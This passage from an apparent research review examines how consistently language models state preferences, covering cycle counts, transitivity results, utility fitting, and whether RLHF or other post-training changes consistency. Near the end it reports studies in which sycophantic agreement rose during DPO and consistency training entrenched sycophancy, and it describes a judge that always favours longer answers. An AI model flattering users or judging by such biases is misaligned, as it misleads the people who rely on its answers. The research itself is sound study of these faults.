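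A researcher can count the cycles without checking each triple. In a triple with no cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option that wins $w$ of its comparisons does this in $w(w-1)/2$ triples, so the number of cycles among $n$ options is

$$C = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

If a model's choices among ten options form a perfect ranking, the options' win counts run from 9 down to 0, the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over those counts is 120, and there are no cycles. Reversing one choice so that the last option beats the first creates eight three-option cycles. If the second option beats the first instead, there are still no cycles, because the choices fit a ranking with those two options swapped. A low cycle count therefore shows that a model's choices closely fit some ranking, but that ranking may be the wrong one.

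### Transitivity without accuracy

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models on judging summaries, choosing relevant documents and putting events in order. The table gives results for five of the models when they judged which of two summaries was more coherent, including how often each model kept its choice when the summaries swapped places.

| Model | Transitivity | Order swapped | Negation | Agreement with people |
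|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1% | 72.8% | 84.9% | 72.7% |

Mistral-7B was far more transitive than GPT-3.5 but agreed with people slightly less often. Neither Mistral-7B nor Llama-3-8B did better than chance on negation. Position bias may explain part of Mistral's high transitivity. If the summaries always appear in the same order, a model that always picks the first one will produce a perfectly transitive ranking regardless of their content.

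When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before choosing, all ten became less transitive on this task. DeepSeek-V2's transitivity fell from 93.1% to 79.4%, while its agreement with people rose from 72.7% to 74.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that writing out the reasoning led the models to apply different standards to different comparisons.

### Do larger models have coherent preferences?

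Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They used 500 such outcomes, put each pair in both orders, and usually asked each question ten times. They then fitted a formula much like Bradley-Terry:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

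Here $\mu$ is the average value that a model's choices imply for an outcome, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that value, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the formula predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit a single scale of value.

The fitted utility model predicted the choices of larger models better. Cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of triples in the largest ones. At that rate, the 120 triples among ten options would contain about one cycle. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, phrasing, punctuation or option labels.

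Some of this consistency may come from easy comparisons. The outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of ten dollars, and a model doesn't need detailed values to rank those two.

The researchers also averaged over the two orders, so a model that answered "A" both times counted as indifferent. They defend this with an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It always took the car over $1,000 and always took $10,000 over the car, but at $3,000 it answered "A" in either order. GPT-4o could plausibly be indifferent at $3,000, but Liu and colleagues' test would count the same behaviour as a failure.

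### Replies to the coherence claim

A model that has to choose will produce a ranking even if it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this with questions about the value of lives in different countries. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it consistently valued the lives equally when the scale had five points and a neutral midpoint.

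*Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same problem more widely. When 24 models were allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. These rates show how many firm preferences may come from the answer format, but not that the models were confused, since "depends" can be a sensible answer to a moral question.

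Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers one outcome to another, improving the preferred outcome shouldn't make the model choose the other one. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had 16 model configurations compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A set of seven results passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

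Only 59.5% of the sets passed on average, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them with each other. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full model, so it did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points. These gains differ from the fall in transitivity that Liu and colleagues saw, but these models were newer and the task was different.

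The pass rate is strict about dips, since a single small one fails a whole set, but it counts a flat line as a pass. A model that always chose the unrelated outcome, however good the alternative became, would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58.0% of sets, the lowest share of any configuration. Its high pass rate may partly reflect choices that didn't respond to the improvements.

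Counting cycles can also miss a subtler inconsistency. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus the usual kind of random error, it would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% would break this rule without creating a cycle among its usual choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations too large for such errors to explain, which suggests the models were switching between several rankings.

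Prices offer another way to test consistency. The difference between a model's valuations of two offers should match the compensation it gives when prompted to compare them directly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies this kind of test and concludes that models' numerical judgments are inconsistent with one another.

### How much is due to RLHF?

RLHF trains a model to write answers that score well, not to choose between options, so any effect on these tests would be a side effect. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model just before and just after RLHF. Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, which had already had post-training, so their results can't show what RLHF added. Larger models may also have had different post-training, which makes it hard to attribute the trend to size alone.

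Even a before-and-after comparison could mislead if training made the model less random. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, and training raises all three figures to 95%. Its choices would be more consistent, even though it still favours the same option in each pair.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked twice | 52% | 90.5% |
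| Triples that form a cycle | 24% | 5% |

Both measures improve greatly, but the ranking stays the same. If A is the worst option, the model now makes the wrong choice more often. To separate the two effects, a researcher could ask each question many times and look for cycles in the majority choices, or adjust the settings until the models were equally random.

Ajayi and colleagues' results for GLM-4.5 show the difficulty. The pass rate was 10.1% for the base model and 79.5% for the tuned model without reasoning. But they calculated the base model's preferences from its probabilities, which show even tiny dips, and estimated the tuned model's from 20 answers per comparison. The base model did slightly better on two less strict measures of whether choices followed the order of the seven versions. The comparison also covers all of post-training, not just RLHF.

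In contrast, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared base and tuned versions of several models and found that the base versions were generally more consistent. The questions covered topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. On a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to about 0.46, the base version of Llama 3 scored 0.12 across related questions, the tuned version 0.19 and the human participants 0.29. However, the tuned Llama 3 was more consistent than the base version when the researchers only reworded a question.

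Their measure builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of answer probabilities, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, as in the measure of variety. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, the divergence is 0.03. If it falls from 100% to 0%, the divergence is 1. The favoured answer changes in both cases, but the less certain model scores as far more consistent. Base models may therefore have scored well partly because they were less certain of their answers.

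Other studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the change. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA were mostly more consistent than the original under rewording and negation. *The One-Word Census* (2026) followed OLMo 3.1 32B through each stage of training and recorded how often it gave the most common answer among 105 other models. That share rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the model's conformity little. The share measures similarity to other models, which can differ from a model's consistency with itself.

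Training directly on comparisons can also improve consistency. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict human choices from the 2020 summarisation data, after reversing 10% of the labels to simulate mistakes. They also tried removing contradictions from those labels and adding negated questions.

| Training | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order swapped | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
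| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Labels with mistakes | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Contradictions removed | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Contradictions removed, negated questions added | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Removing the contradictions made the model more transitive but no better at predicting people's choices. Its answers to negated questions became more consistent only when the training included such questions, so improving transitivity wasn't enough. This was supervised training for judging summaries, so it doesn't show what RLHF does to a model that writes answers.

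The five training paths in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* would suit this comparison, but that study measures which values a model favours rather than how consistently it chooses. None of these studies isolates the effect of an RLHF stage on whether a model's choices stay consistent when questions are repeated, reworded or negated, or on whether its preferences form cycles, so it is still unclear whether RLHF makes a model's own choices more consistent.

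### Why a consistent model can be wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score almost 100% on every test in this section, but it would still choose a padded, inaccurate reply over a short, correct one. It would make the same choice every time, however the question is worded and whichever answer comes first. When asked which answer is worse, it would name the shorter one. Its choices would never form a cycle unless two answers were equally long.

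Sycophantic answers can also be consistent. A model that always agrees with the user contradicts itself only when the user's opinion changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. Tests that only repeat or reword a question would miss this increase because they leave the user's opinion unchanged.

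Rewarding consistency can make a fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training for consistency increased sycophancy by 19.8% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes the tuned version's resistance to RLHF. However, that version also went through the other stages of Meta's post-training, so one of those could be responsible.

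Consistency tests are still useful because they can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If a question has one right answer and a model answers two wordings of it differently, at least one answer is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs must get at least 10% of its answers to them wrong. The test can't set an upper limit on the error rate, since a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time.

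Consistency also matters when a program uses a model's choices to sort a list. Sorting ten answers by merging short ranked lists takes at most 25 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair, but this assumes that the model's choices on the skipped pairs would fit the ranking. Liu and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini produced slightly better rankings than GPT-3.5, despite agreeing with people slightly less often on individual pairs, and they attribute this to its higher transitivity. But Mistral-7B was more transitive than either and produced the worst rankings of the five models tested.

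A consistent ranking may not predict what a model does outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Model judges that weren't told the promised outcome chose the work done for a highly ranked one only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told the models directly to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of the time.
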